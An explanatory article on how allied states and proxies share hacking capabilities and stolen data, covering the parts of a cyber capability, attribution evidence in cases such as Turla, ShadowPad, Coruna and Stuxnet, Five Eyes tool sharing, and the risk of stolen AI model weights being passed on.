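# Sharing of hacking tools and stolen data among allied states and proxies

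## What does it mean for a state to share a hacking capability?

States that cooperate in espionage or war sometimes share the means of breaking into computers. They may provide software, training, access to a network that one partner has already hacked, or files copied from it, either to an allied government or to a group outside government that works with one. Both sides usually have reasons to keep the sharing secret, so what the public knows comes mostly from security companies, court filings, leaks and official statements.

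In an access hand-off, one group lets another into a network that it has already compromised. For example, hackers employed by one country's intelligence service might break into the network of a port operator abroad, spend two months learning which machines run the cargo bookings, and obtain an administrator's password. They then send the password and the address of the staff's remote login page to a group in a friendly country, which logs in and erases the booking system. The second group doesn't have to find a flaw in the port's software because the first group has already done that work, and the first group keeps its own software, servers and methods to itself.

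A hacking capability has several parts, and a state can share one and keep the rest. What the recipient gains depends on which part it gets, so it would be wrong to describe the episode as one country giving another "cyber weapons".

### The parts of a capability

In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, an essay drawn from his book on military cyber commands, Smeets (2022) lists five parts of a hacking capability: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. In *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities*, DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues (2021) divide it somewhat differently and make training a separate part. They criticise governments for treating the spread of hacking as a problem of malware exports, which overlooks most of what an operation involves.

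People come first on Smeets's list. He says a force needs analysts who search for software flaws, developers, testers and keyboard operators, but also linguists, lawyers and specialists who choose targets. A state can share people by lending its own or training its partner's. The recipient can then find new flaws and adapt when a target changes its defences, so the benefit outlasts any single piece of code, though it arrives slowly. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets contrasts countries that think six weeks of training will produce an operator with others that have concluded it takes at least a year.

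An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, the exploit is called a "zero-day", and no patch exists to stop it. Exploits for flaws the maker knows about are called "N-days", and they still work wherever a patch is missing or has not been installed. Smeets puts the average wait for a patch at 150 days for the systems that supervise industrial machinery. A partner that receives an exploit can enter machines it could not enter before. But the exploit may not give it an administrator's powers, and it still has to widen its access, avoid detection and decide what to do. Attackers often need to link several exploits in a chain.

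For these reasons Smeets, in the same interview, calls exploits perhaps the least important part of a military cyber force. His interviewer raised the cases of WannaCry, a North Korean attack, and NotPetya, a Russian one. Both spread around the world in 2017 and relied on an exploit that had leaked from US intelligence. Smeets agreed that without the leaked American tools the damage would probably have spread much less widely. His low ranking of exploits therefore fits a government building a force over many years better than a group with a single purpose. A group that already has operators and malware, and lacks only a way in, could gain a great deal from one good exploit. The leak itself was not sharing, and Smeets's book, according to American University's *Book Review*, distinguishes intentional transfers from unintentional ones.

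Tools are the malware and other software that intruders use after getting in with an exploit or a stolen password. A borrowed tool lets a group keep access to a machine after a restart, copy files from it or wipe it, even if the group lacks the skill to write such software. Security researchers have long suspected that Chinese groups get tools from a shared supplier. DeSombre and colleagues describe the theory of a "digital quartermaster", a single office that writes malware and issues it to several Chinese groups, which would explain why their malware is similar. Bund (2025), in *Hand and Glove*, gives a criminal example. The Russia-based network behind DanaBot, a program for stealing information, made one version for criminal customers and another for espionage. Unidentified users, possibly states, used the second version against military and diplomatic targets.

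Smeets uses "infrastructure" broadly, to include the ranges on which operators rehearse, the databases in which they record possible targets, and what he calls control infrastructure. Investigators' reports usually concern control infrastructure, which consists of the servers, domains and accounts from which someone runs an intrusion. A group that borrows these can direct its malware and collect stolen files through machines that do not lead back to it. Money is seldom the obstacle to acquiring infrastructure. Smeets reports that the Russian group known as Fancy Bear spent a little over $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election, which most governments could afford. It is harder to get infrastructure that conceals who is using it. According to Bund, Chinese contractors hijack routers and similar equipment belonging to organisations in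 other countries and link them into relay networks, through which state hackers send their traffic.

Lending a range for rehearsing attacks would provide a different kind of help. Researchers attribute Stuxnet, the operation that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, to the United States and Israel. Before the operation, the attackers rebuilt part of the plant and tested their code on real centrifuges, which few states could do alone.

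Organisation is the hardest part to picture one state giving another. It covers who chooses targets, who approves an operation, and how developers, operators and analysts divide the work. Smeets explains its value by comparing two ways of stealing a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can smash the window of a parked car on a dark street and run. To take the bag from one particular car at two in the afternoon, while it is moving, a thief needs to know the route, the timing and what to do if something goes wrong. Indiscriminate hacking resembles the first theft. Help with organisation lets a state carry out operations more like the second, repeatedly hitting chosen targets at chosen times.

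The United Arab Emirates acquired people, tools and organisation together, but from private firms rather than an allied government. DeSombre and colleagues recount that Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism coordinator, advised the country to create a cyber surveillance agency. His company, Good Harbor Consulting, helped build it from 2008 to 2010. The firm designed the agency's structure and hired American subcontractors to set up covert networks and train Emirati staff. Later another US company, CyberPoint, supplied a team mostly of former US intelligence officers. They looked for weaknesses in targets, developed or bought malware and helped the Emiratis run operations, some of them against dissidents and US citizens.

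Lewis (2024), in *Is There a Cyber Arms Race?*, a review of Smeets's book, argues that such transfers are not central to cyber conflict. He points out that none of the major cyber powers relies on outside suppliers or training, and that hackers and hacking software are plentiful on the open market. His argument about suppliers is sound for Russia, China or the United States, but it has less force for recipients that start with little, such as the Emirati agency, whose capability outsiders greatly improved. Lewis would also add strategy or doctrine as a sixth part of a capability, since a state may have the other five and not know what to use them for. Smeets (2022) argues in *Security Studies* that a state's willingness to share also varies with the part in question.

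### Access and stolen data

Smeets's five parts are what a force needs to operate. A state can also share what hacking produces: access to compromised networks and the data taken from them.

A recipient who is given access doesn't have to break in. The group in the port example could act within hours against a target it might never have breached by itself. But the password opened only one company's network, and would have stopped working once the company noticed and changed it. Criminals have traded in access for years, which is good evidence that it can be shared separately from the rest of a hacking capability. DeSombre and colleagues cite a US indictment of a member of a group called Fxmsp, who allegedly employed a sales manager. The group broke into corporate networks, installed malware to maintain its access, and sold entry on criminal forums at prices that depended on the victim and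 the level of access.

Stolen data can be useful for the access it gives or for its content. Passwords and other credentials let a recipient log in to the victim's accounts immediately. Bund reports that a Russian state-linked group, which researchers call Void Blizzard, specialises in buying stolen credentials on criminal markets and using them to enter ministries, defence companies and political parties in NATO and EU countries. A recipient of stolen emails can learn what an opponent intends, put pressure on the people who wrote them, or publish the emails, and stolen technical drawings can save it years of research. A recipient needs no hackers to use this second kind of data, so a list of names and addresses is useful even to an armed group with no programmers.

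### Proxies and the services behind them

Many recipients are proxies, meaning groups outside a state's own services that act with its direction, support or tolerance. This definition is wide, and there are many others; Maurer (2016) proposed a framework for sorting the "diverse array of existing proxy definitions". Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*, distinguishes states that delegate work to proxies from those that orchestrate them or support them passively. States usually use proxies so that they can deny involvement. Lewis thinks all the major powers use private actors in this way.

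Units whose members work for the state are at one end of the range, and they are not proxies. Western governments attribute NotPetya to one such unit, Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence. Security companies knew the unit by its intrusions and named it Sandworm. Such names refer to a state-linked hacking group, meaning a cluster of intrusions that researchers attribute to a state's service or its contractors. Issuing malware to a service's own unit does not count as sharing, because the service is equipping its own staff.

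The next group is contractors. According to Bund, China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, oversees more than 100 contracting companies. They search for software flaws and build tools, and some also carry out espionage. Paying contractors does not guarantee that they will follow orders or act carefully. In April 2020, a researcher at one such company, Sichuan Silence, used a previously unknown flaw against 81,000 firewalls. When victims began repairs, the researcher released ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) to cover the traces. US officials later said the attack could have caused oil rigs to malfunction.

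Criminals who take on occasional tasks are further removed from the state. US prosecutors charged in 2017 that Russian security officers had recruited Aleksey Belan, a hacker already on the FBI's most-wanted list, to break into Yahoo. The operation obtained credentials for at least 500 million email accounts. Proxies can also help the state, as in this case, where Belan supplied the skill and his handlers received the data.

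At the far end, a state merely leaves a group alone. Bund describes an understanding in Russia by which criminals escape prosecution as long as they spare Russian targets and do occasional favours. Some of their software checks a computer's language settings and deletes itself if the machine appears to be Russian. In the European database of cyber incidents that Bund uses, only 3.6 per cent of the incidents traced to Russia had victims inside the country. The share was more than eight times as high for the United States and nearly fourteen times as high for EU members. The database draws on public reporting, which may well miss Russian victims, but missing reports alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The state gives such a gang safety from arrest but may never give it an exploit or a password, so proof that a government tolerates a group does not prove that the government shares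 anything with the group.

Hacktivist groups, which claim attacks in the name of a cause, can fall anywhere on this range. Some are independent, and others are names that state services use for their own operations.

Four services come up repeatedly in the Iranian and Russian cases:

- MOIS is Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, its civilian intelligence service.
- The IRGC, or Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, is a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army, with intelligence and cyber units of its own.
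- The FSB, or Federal Security Service, is Russia's domestic security service, and it also spies abroad through hacking; one of its centres both investigates cybercrime and runs espionage.
- The GRU is Russia's military intelligence service, the parent of Unit 74455.

### Why AI models raise the same question

Some stolen data is itself a capability. An AI model's weights, for example, are the numbers, fixed in training, that make the model work. The developer stores them as files, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's consent.

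The theft of the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, would be harder to remedy than the theft of a password or an exploit. The port operator can change its password, and a software maker can issue a patch, but a developer has no comparable way to disable a copy of its model that runs on someone else's machines. The thief could give a copy to an ally or a proxy and lose only its exclusive hold on the model, and the recipient could then pass it on too. This is called onward transfer, which means passing to a third party something obtained by theft or gift. Because of it, knowing who first stole the model would not be enough to determine who ends up with it.

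## How can an outsider tell sharing from theft, purchase or coincidence?

Outsiders seldom see one group let another into a network. Investigators at the port operator could see that one group had broken in and that someone later used a real password to erase the booking system. The operator's logs would look much the same whether the first group shared the password, sold it or had it stolen, or the second intruder obtained it separately.

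### Four traces and their other explanations

Researchers who argue that two groups cooperate usually point to victims, code, servers or announcements that the groups have in common.

A second group may enter networks that another group entered earlier, as happened with POLONIUM, a group in Lebanon that researchers connect with Iranian intelligence. This can suggest sharing, but foreign ministries and telephone companies interest many governments, and several groups can be inside one network without knowing of each other. A criminal may also sell the same access twice, or an intruder may find another group's way in and use it without asking. The sequence is stronger evidence of sharing if the victims are obscure and the second group repeatedly arrives soon after the first.

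Two groups may also use the same private code, meaning software that nobody has published or put on open sale. One may have given it to the other, but one may instead have stolen it, or both may have bought it from the same supplier. Leaks can give several groups the same code too. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Russian, North Korean and Chinese governments have all reused EternalBlue, an exploit that the United States allegedly built and that was used in WannaCry and NotPetya after it leaked. Nobody takes this reuse as evidence that the United States helped those governments.

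Shared servers are weaker evidence of cooperation than they may seem, because hosting companies rent the same machines to unrelated customers, often one after another. The reported overlap between the Russian group Gamaredon and North Korea's Lazarus depends on a shared server. *Understanding Russia-Iran Collaboration in Cyberspace*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses a suggestion that Iranian hacktivists used a hosting provider in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, but a customer can rent space from a Russian company without the Russian state's help. Intelligence services also take over each other's servers for their own purposes.

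The fourth trace is hacktivist groups announcing attacks together. CSIS describes claims that several Russian groups and Handala Hack, which is thought to be a front for Iran's MOIS, simultaneously published information on Telegram about targeting Israeli energy facilities. The groups can read each other's public channels and react to the same news, and declaring an alliance is easy. Even if their administrators planned the posts together, that would not show that the Russian and Iranian governments had agreed to anything.

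Several kinds of overlap between two groups make a stronger case for sharing than one does, but only if they have separate causes. A single theft can produce overlap in victims, code and servers.

### Turla took an Iranian group's tools

Turla is an espionage group that Western agencies associate with Russia. In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advisories about Neuron and Nautilus, two pieces of malware that Turla was using alongside its own toolkit, Snake. A reader at the time could easily have assumed Turla had written all three.

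*Waterbug*, a June 2019 report by the security company Symantec, describes a Middle Eastern victim's network in which one hacking group's server seemed to deliver another group's malware. Crambus, which others call APT34 or OilRig and link to Iran, had been in the network since at least November 2017. On 11 January 2018 a tool belonging to Turla, the group Symantec calls Waterbug, appeared on one of the computers. The next day the same computer downloaded a modified copy of Mimikatz, a public program for stealing passwords, from a server that Crambus controlled. Symantec believed that only Turla used that version of Mimikatz.

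Symantec considered whether the two groups were collaborating, but found no further evidence of it. Crambus might have made the version of Mimikatz itself, but that version had been seen in only one other attack, on a British educational target in 2017, where a known Turla tool had installed it. Turla might have wanted investigators to blame Crambus, but then it would have had little reason to attack other machines in the same network from its own servers. Leaked Crambus documents also showed that outsiders could break into Poison Frog, the control panel from which Crambus ran its malware. Symantec concluded that Turla had probably hijacked the server, but said it did not know why.

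The NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA) went much further in a joint advisory that October, judging that Neuron and Nautilus were "very likely" Iranian in origin and that the people behind them were "almost certainly" unaware of what Turla was doing. NSA (2019) and NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) give nearly identical accounts.

Their argument had three main parts. In some networks, someone using an internet address associated with Iranian groups had installed the malware first, and Turla's servers had connected to the same copy later. Turla needed the malware's cryptographic keys to do this. Turla had also searched for another Iranian backdoor (a hidden means of getting back into a machine) at addresses in at least 35 countries. Investigators recovered a log of the search from one victim, covering more than 3,500 addresses, with the promising ones marked "MAY BE SHELL". Finally, Turla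 had put its own malware on the machines from which an Iranian group ran its operations, and had copied out records of the operators' keystrokes, lists of current victims, passwords, and the code needed to build new versions of tools such as Neuron.

The agencies treated the search as a sign that Turla was working alone, since it evidently did not know where all the backdoors were. The search does not prove this, because an ally could hand over a tool and keep its list of victims secret. Turla's malware on the Iranians' own machines is much harder to reconcile with a gift. The agencies did not publish the stolen files, so outsiders have to trust them on this point. Still, a break-in of this kind explains the keys, code, servers and common victims together.

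The advisory also weakened part of Symantec's reasoning. Symantec had attributed the Mimikatz version to Turla partly because of its packer, a wrapper that disguises software. It had found the same packer on the installer for Neuron, which it treated as Turla's own program. If Neuron was Iranian, the packer was less certain to be Turla's. Symantec's conclusion probably still holds, since Turla could have wrapped an Iranian program in its own packer. But a mistake about who wrote one tool can easily affect the attribution of the next.

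### ShadowPad came from a common supplier

ShadowPad is a modular backdoor. Secureworks' *ShadowPad Malware Analysis* traces its use by one Chinese government-sponsored group to at least 2017. Other Chinese groups have used it since 2019, and Secureworks links some to the Ministry of State Security and others to the armed forces. An analyst who finds this private code in two intrusions therefore has to decide what the match implies about the intruders.

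In *ShadowPad*, a study for the security company SentinelOne, Hsieh and Chen (2021) tried to work out how the groups had obtained the malware of that name. They had a 2015 copy of its controller, the program an operator uses to manage infected machines. Its menus listed a fixed set of plugins and offered no way to add more. This counts against the idea that the groups had developed ShadowPad jointly, since only the original developer could extend the controller. Users also could not choose which plugins went into their copies. Most of about a hundred samples contained fewer than nine plugins, enough to install the backdoor and keep it in contact with a server but do little else. Hsieh and Chen concluded that someone was probably selling the plugins separately.

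Hsieh and Chen had no invoice or price list for ShadowPad. They inferred a sale partly because the suspected author, "whg", and his associate "Rose" had both sold malware since the early 2000s. But a government "digital quartermaster" might restrict the plugins as tightly as a seller would. Friendship could also explain some of the copies. Rose had worked from 2011 to 2017 with two other men in Chengdu whose groups used ShadowPad, and Hsieh and Chen suspected that close associates there were sharing resources. They also acknowledged that some users might have cracked copies. They have good evidence that a single developer controlled ShadowPad, but only circumstantial evidence that anyone paid for it.

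For attribution, the exact arrangement matters less than the existence of a common supplier. Two groups that use ShadowPad both had some route to its developer, but they may never have dealt with each other. Hsieh and Chen observed that some groups stopped writing their own backdoors once they had ShadowPad, which removed one way for analysts to tell them apart. They advised researchers not to name a ShadowPad user without strong supporting evidence, and that advice still applies. In 2025 Trend Micro identified 21 companies in 15 countries that had been targeted in a set of ShadowPad intrusions. In some of these intrusions the attacker also deployed ransomware from a previously unreported family, which makes it harder to treat ShadowPad as a sign of espionage alone.

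The groups in the SentinelOne and Secureworks studies are all Chinese. Even if a Chinese office issued ShadowPad to them, that would not show that China gives tools to Russia, Iran or North Korea.

### Coruna and the trade in exploits

Exploits can spread further than ShadowPad did, across borders and between groups with different aims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that form five complete chains. The kit checked a phone's model and software version, then loaded the exploits that fitted. It worked on software versions Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023.

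Google's researchers found the kit three times in 2025. In February they captured parts of it in use by a customer of a company that sells surveillance technology. In the summer they found it on compromised Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected iPhone users. At the end of the year it appeared on a large number of fake Chinese finance websites, where it attacked any visiting iPhone that ran a suitable version of iOS. The criminals behind these sites used malware that searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. They once installed a version of the kit that still contained the developers' internal names, which showed Google that it was probably called Coruna.

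Google's February capture shows that a commercial customer had the exploits before either of the later two uses. This makes it less plausible that Russian intelligence was supplying Chinese hackers, which an investigator who had seen only those later uses might have concluded from the shared code and the two countries' partnership. Google called the route "unclear" and suggested an active market in second-hand exploits. The kit's age is consistent with this. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use, Apple had fixed one of the main flaws it relied on, and an owner loses less by reselling exploits that no longer work on updated phones. But an owner also loses less by giving such exploits away, so the kit's age doesn't show whether it was sold or given away. Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another, on a second set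 of iPhone exploits called DarkSword that several groups had adopted.

Two accounts link Coruna to the United States. The first comes from the security company iVerify, which found the kit independently and, according to SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit 'Coruna' Found Powering Global Attacks*, published its analysis on the same day as Google. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes iVerify's Rocky Cole, who told WIRED that the kit resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. Schneier also quotes a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the US defence contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit.

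Peter Williams, an Australian former executive at Trenchant, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets from his employer and admitted selling exploits to a Russian broker. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he took eight exploit components over three years. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams signed contracts with the broker that provided for an initial payment and further payments for support, sent the components by encrypted means, and received cryptocurrency. The broker openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the US Treasury as saying that the firm, Operation Zero, then sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

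The available evidence does not establish that Williams sold Coruna to Russia, although Trenchant appears in both stories and the dates allow it. The Justice Department's sentencing announcement does not mention Coruna, and the Treasury statement does not name the user. A sale by Williams would also not explain how the surveillance company's customer and the Chinese criminals got Coruna. Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) treats the two separately, reporting the Williams sales as certain and Coruna's American origin as possible. The Williams case proves that a Russian buyer can obtain private American exploits through an ordinary commercial contract, with no friendly government involved.

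The commercial market for hacking tools is large. DeSombre and colleagues examined a Google list of 129 zero-days that attackers had used since 2014. Researchers had publicly attributed only 72 of them, including 14 to private companies, more than to any single state. The Atlantic Council's *Surveillance Technology at the Fair* (2021) compared exhibitors at arms fairs with the companies at a leading surveillance trade show. It found that 75 per cent of the firms likely to be selling interception or intrusion technology had marketed it to governments outside their home continent. Five had marketed to Russia or China. The Atlantic Council's figures cover marketing rather than completed sales, and its data include few Chinese firms. Even so, anyone who finds two friendly states using the same exploit has to rule out a common seller before concluding that they shared it.

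Sale and sharing can also overlap. A government might tell a contractor to sell to an ally cheaply, or license an export that it could have blocked. The company is then carrying out the state's decision. An invoice would show who paid, but not whether the seller's government had approved. In the Williams case, the government whose tools he sold had clearly not approved, since it put him in prison.

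### Four grades of evidence

Claims about sharing fall into four grades, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Documents or admissions. These include contracts, internal files, guilty pleas and public acknowledgements by a government that took part. Williams's plea belongs here. A leaked file belongs here only once someone has good grounds to think it genuine, and an indictment that has not led to a conviction is still an accusation.
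2. An assessment with stated confidence. A government agency or security company has examined technical evidence and says how sure it is. The joint advisory on Turla is a good example, because the agencies also explained much of their reasoning.
3. A claim from one interested source. CSIS found that reports of Russian and Iranian hackers collaborating in the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran stemmed from one unverified Ukrainian intelligence assessment. Ukraine is well placed to watch Russian hackers. It also benefits if its allies believe that Russia is helping Iran against the United States.
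4. Inference from overlap alone. Two groups share a victim, a tool, a server or a moment of publication, and nothing else connects them. An argument that two ShadowPad users must be cooperating would be in this grade.

Each grade applies to one claim, so a single case can have several grades. The evidence for Williams's sale to the broker is an admission. The Treasury says the broker resold the tools, but it has not published evidence or stated its level of confidence, and the US government is an injured party. In the Coruna case, Google observed the three users directly but only inferred a second-hand market. The two former employees' account of the kit's origin is better than rumour because both knew the company's iPhone tools, but outsiders cannot check it.

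If ten newspapers report one Ukrainian assessment, the claim still has only one source, so the repetition does not raise its grade. Details can also change as the story spreads. SecurityWeek, for example, called Coruna a kit "originally used by Russian state actors", although Google had seen the surveillance company's customer use it first.

A claim in the lowest grade may still be true. Before June 2019, someone who suspected that Turla was using Iranian servers, based only on a shared victim, would have been right. But they would have had no good way to show it or to tell theft from cooperation.

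### What security companies can see, and what they sell

Much of the technical evidence comes from security companies, whose view depends on where their products are installed and who asks them for help. Symantec saw Turla use Iranian infrastructure against one organisation, but British and American agencies found that it had done so against many, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*. Symantec had also not seen how the intruders first got in, so it could only guess why Turla wanted the server. A company may also learn of an operation because it is a target. SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke*, on more recent intrusions by China-linked groups, describes the attackers scouting SentinelOne's own systems in October 2024.

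Careless or large-scale operations are easier to see than careful ones. Google retrieved the complete Coruna kit only after criminals had spread it across very many websites. When the suspected Russian group targeted selected users in Ukraine, Google collected only some of the exploits before the server shut down. If the criminals had never obtained the kit, the public would know far less about it.

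Companies also publish research to attract customers, which affects what they cover and how much they disclose. Cooperation between two hostile states makes a better headline than two groups renting from the same hosting firm. Symantec told readers that its paying customers had received more details about Turla. SentinelOne published screenshots of the ShadowPad controller but not the file, because the parties had agreed only to the screenshots. In both cases, other researchers had less evidence to check than the company did. Companies also invent their own names for groups, which makes it hard for a newcomer to notice when two reports describe the same intrusion and should not be counted twice.

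The reports still have some value despite these incentives. Symantec could have announced an alliance when it saw Russian malware coming from an Iranian group's server, but it said that a hostile takeover was more likely. Google admitted that it did not know how Coruna had spread. Google and iVerify each found Coruna independently, so the evidence that the kit exists does not depend on either company's word, but their agreement does not show how it passed from one user to the next.

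The gaps in what companies see also affect estimates of how common sharing is. Investigators are most likely to detect shared code and servers. Training leaves nothing on a victim's computer, and a password passed between two services shows up, if at all, as a normal login. Public cases therefore probably omit some real sharing. They probably also include some cases that were not sharing, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

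## What does sharing look like among the United States and its allies?

The best-documented cases of states sharing hacking capabilities involve the United States and its allies, largely because insiders revealed them. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists secret NSA files in 2013. Officials who had worked on Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's centrifuges, described it anonymously to reporters. An investigator who examined only the victims' computers could have learned very little of this.

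### Stuxnet had two owners

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) is based on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials. The cyberattack programme against Iran, code-named Olympic Games, began in 2006 under President George W. Bush. Its planners first sent in a small program to map the computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz and report back to the NSA. The NSA and Unit 8200, part of Israel's military, then jointly wrote a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine.

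The United States brought Israel in partly because Unit 8200's technical skill rivalled the NSA's and Israel knew a great deal about how Natanz operated. American officials also wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing the plant. Several of them told Sanger that the only way to convince the Israelis that the worm was working was to involve them deeply in every aspect of the programme, which probably explains why the Americans held back so little.

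Accounts differ on where the worm was tested. *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) reported that Israel had tested it at Dimona, its nuclear complex. A year later Sanger described tests at American national laboratories, on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. Both countries may have run tests, or each account's sources may have known only about their own side's part.

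Sanger describes no written agreement between the two governments. The main control he reports on the American side is the approval of President Barack Obama, who inherited the programme, received updates every few weeks and authorised each next step. But his approval could not stop Israel from changing its own copy of the code. In the summer of 2010 the worm spread from an engineer's computer to the internet, where security researchers found it. One of the officials who briefed Obama said, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis", and added that the officials did not know whether Americans had been involved. Vice President Joe Biden blamed Israel.

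Sanger says it is unclear who introduced the error. American officials suspected Israel, but they had a reason to blame their partner, so their suspicion is weak evidence. They were also unsure what part their own side had played, which is more informative because it suggests that the White House did not have a full record of changes to a weapon it was using. Obama let the attacks continue, and a later version disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running.

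A second dispute concerned Flame, a program that secretly mapped and monitored Iranian networks. According to Nakashima, Miller and Tate, in *U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts*, the two countries had developed it together, but Israel acted alone when it attacked Iran's oil industry in the spring of 2012. Iran's investigation of the attack exposed Flame. Western officials told the reporters that the operation had apparently surprised the Americans. If so, the United States had neither a veto over Flame's use nor advance warning of it, even though it had helped develop the program.

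The evidence about Flame is less consistent than that about Stuxnet. The officials who spoke to Nakashima and colleagues said Flame was part of Olympic Games, but American officials told Sanger that it was not, and would not say whether the United States was responsible for it. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that Flame and Stuxnet shared some code, which AFP's *US, Israel made Flame virus to thwart Iran* (2012) reported as a sign of ties between two groups of programmers. The shared code supports a connection between the programs but does not identify the countries behind them.

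Even for Stuxnet, the evidence of joint development comes from what officials told reporters. Sanger notes that the companies that analyzed the worm had not concluded who was responsible. The United States had never admitted using such weapons, and the Associated Press (2012) reported that an Israeli government adviser declined to say whether Israel was involved. This evidence is weaker than an open admission by either government but stronger than a claim from one interested source, because reporters at two newspapers heard similar accounts from officials of more than one country.

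### The Five Eyes built a common platform

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and share much of what they collect. Grey Dynamics' *The ‘Five Eyes’ Alliance* traces the arrangement to cooperation in the Second World War. By 2010 the agencies were also sharing their hacking software.

The clearest description is in *Pay attention to that man behind the curtain* (2010), slides by the Canadian agency, then known as CSEC, for a June 2010 conference at the NSA. The slides present WARRIORPRIDE, a platform that runs on a hacked machine and accepts plugins for particular jobs, such as retrieving files or recording network traffic. The five countries had agreed on a common programming interface, called WZOWSKI, so that they could exchange plugins. Britain's agency, GCHQ, had its own version of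 the platform, called DAREDEVIL. CSEC gave the purpose as "Do more with less effort". The partners also kept a shared wiki, where analysts posted technical reports on other hackers' malware.

Outsiders learned what this platform probably looked like on a victim's computer by comparing it with Regin, an elaborate piece of spying malware. Symantec and Kaspersky publicly described Regin in November 2014 without saying who was behind it. The Intercept (2014), a news site with access to Snowden's files, then reported that Regin had turned up at the Belgian telephone company Belgacom and on European Union systems. The files showed that GCHQ had hacked Belgacom and that the NSA had targeted the EU systems. GCHQ would not comment, and the NSA dismissed the report as speculation.

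In January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published the code of QWERTY, a program in Snowden's files that recorded what a victim typed. The code referred to a library called WzowskiLib, and CIO's *Link between NSA and Regin cyberespionage malware becomes clearer* explains that these references tied QWERTY to WARRIORPRIDE and the interface in the Canadian slides.

Ten days after Der Spiegel published QWERTY's code, Kaspersky's *Comparing the Regin module 50251 and the “Qwerty” keylogger* (2015) found that the keylogger's core came from the same source code as one of Regin's plugins. QWERTY also relied on another Regin plugin to intercept keystrokes deep inside Windows, so it could not work on its own. Kaspersky concluded that the developers of QWERTY and Regin were "the same or working together".

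WARRIORPRIDE and Regin are therefore very likely the same platform, or closely related versions of it. Rosenbach, Schmundt and Stöcker (2015), in *Source Code Similarities*, called the match "clear proof" that Regin belonged to the Five Eyes. Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov was more careful, saying in eWeek's *Spy Tool Noted in Leaked NSA Documents Linked to Regin Malware* that the work showed more about the scale of Regin than about its origin. He was right that the code comparison alone could not identify a government, but the leaked files provide that evidence. The magazine also noted references to cricket in QWERTY, but these are weak evidence, since a programmer in any country could have put them there.

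One user of the Five Eyes framework wrote in a document that the partners built it to share code. Researchers have similar technical evidence about ShadowPad, but without such a document they still cannot say how the Chinese groups obtained it.

The slides do not show who could use which plugin or against whom. Kaspersky noticed that QWERTY and a nearly identical plugin in Regin had different identification numbers, and suggested that each user might have its own range of numbers. If so, the agencies could have shared the base while each kept some plugins to itself. CSEC's analysts also complained that the secrecy of "foreign and friendly actors" made it hard to keep operations from interfering with each other. They did not name the friendly actors, so the complaint does not prove that Five Eyes partners hid operations from each other.

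The partners cooperated on more than one platform, developing methods together as well as exchanging finished software. The Intercept (2015) reported in March that Canada appeared to have access to the NSA's QUANTUM tools, some of which redirect a target's browser to a malicious copy of a popular website. In May, The Intercept (2015) described the Network Tradecraft Advancement Team, a joint unit with staff from all five countries. At workshops in Australia and Canada between November 2011 and February 2012, the unit worked on ways to hijack phones' connections to the Google and Samsung app stores and infect the phones with spyware.

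### Raw intercepts went to Israel on conditions

Israel is outside the Five Eyes, but the NSA has sent large amounts of intercepted material to Israel's signals intelligence service, which the agency calls ISNU. NSA's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* (2013) sets out the conditions. The Guardian published the text in September 2013 from Snowden's files, and the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. shares raw intelligence data with Israel, leaked document shows* (2013) dated the agreement to 2009. The NSA "routinely" sent ISNU raw intercepts. These were calls, messages and records of who contacted whom that NSA analysts had not first checked for intelligence value or for information about Americans.

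The memorandum set these limits on ISNU:

- It could not use the material, or equipment bought through the NSA, to target Americans. It also had to apply the privacy rules to people from the other Five Eyes countries.
- It had to destroy any message to or from a US government official as soon as it recognised one.
- Only cleared Israeli intelligence staff who needed the raw material could have access to it.
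- It had to refer outside requests for an American's identity to the NSA, and could release the name only with the NSA's written permission.
- It had to report to the NSA every quarter on the Americans it found in the data, and every year on any violations.

The NSA would train ISNU's staff and check samples of the files it sent them. But once the files had arrived, the NSA relied mainly on ISNU to report its own mistakes. The memorandum was not legally binding, and the two sides agreed not to take disputes to any court. Either could end the arrangement by written notice, which would stop future deliveries but would not recover material already in Israel. The conditions mostly protected Americans' privacy and placed few limits on what Israel could do with information about anyone else, although other agreements may have covered that.

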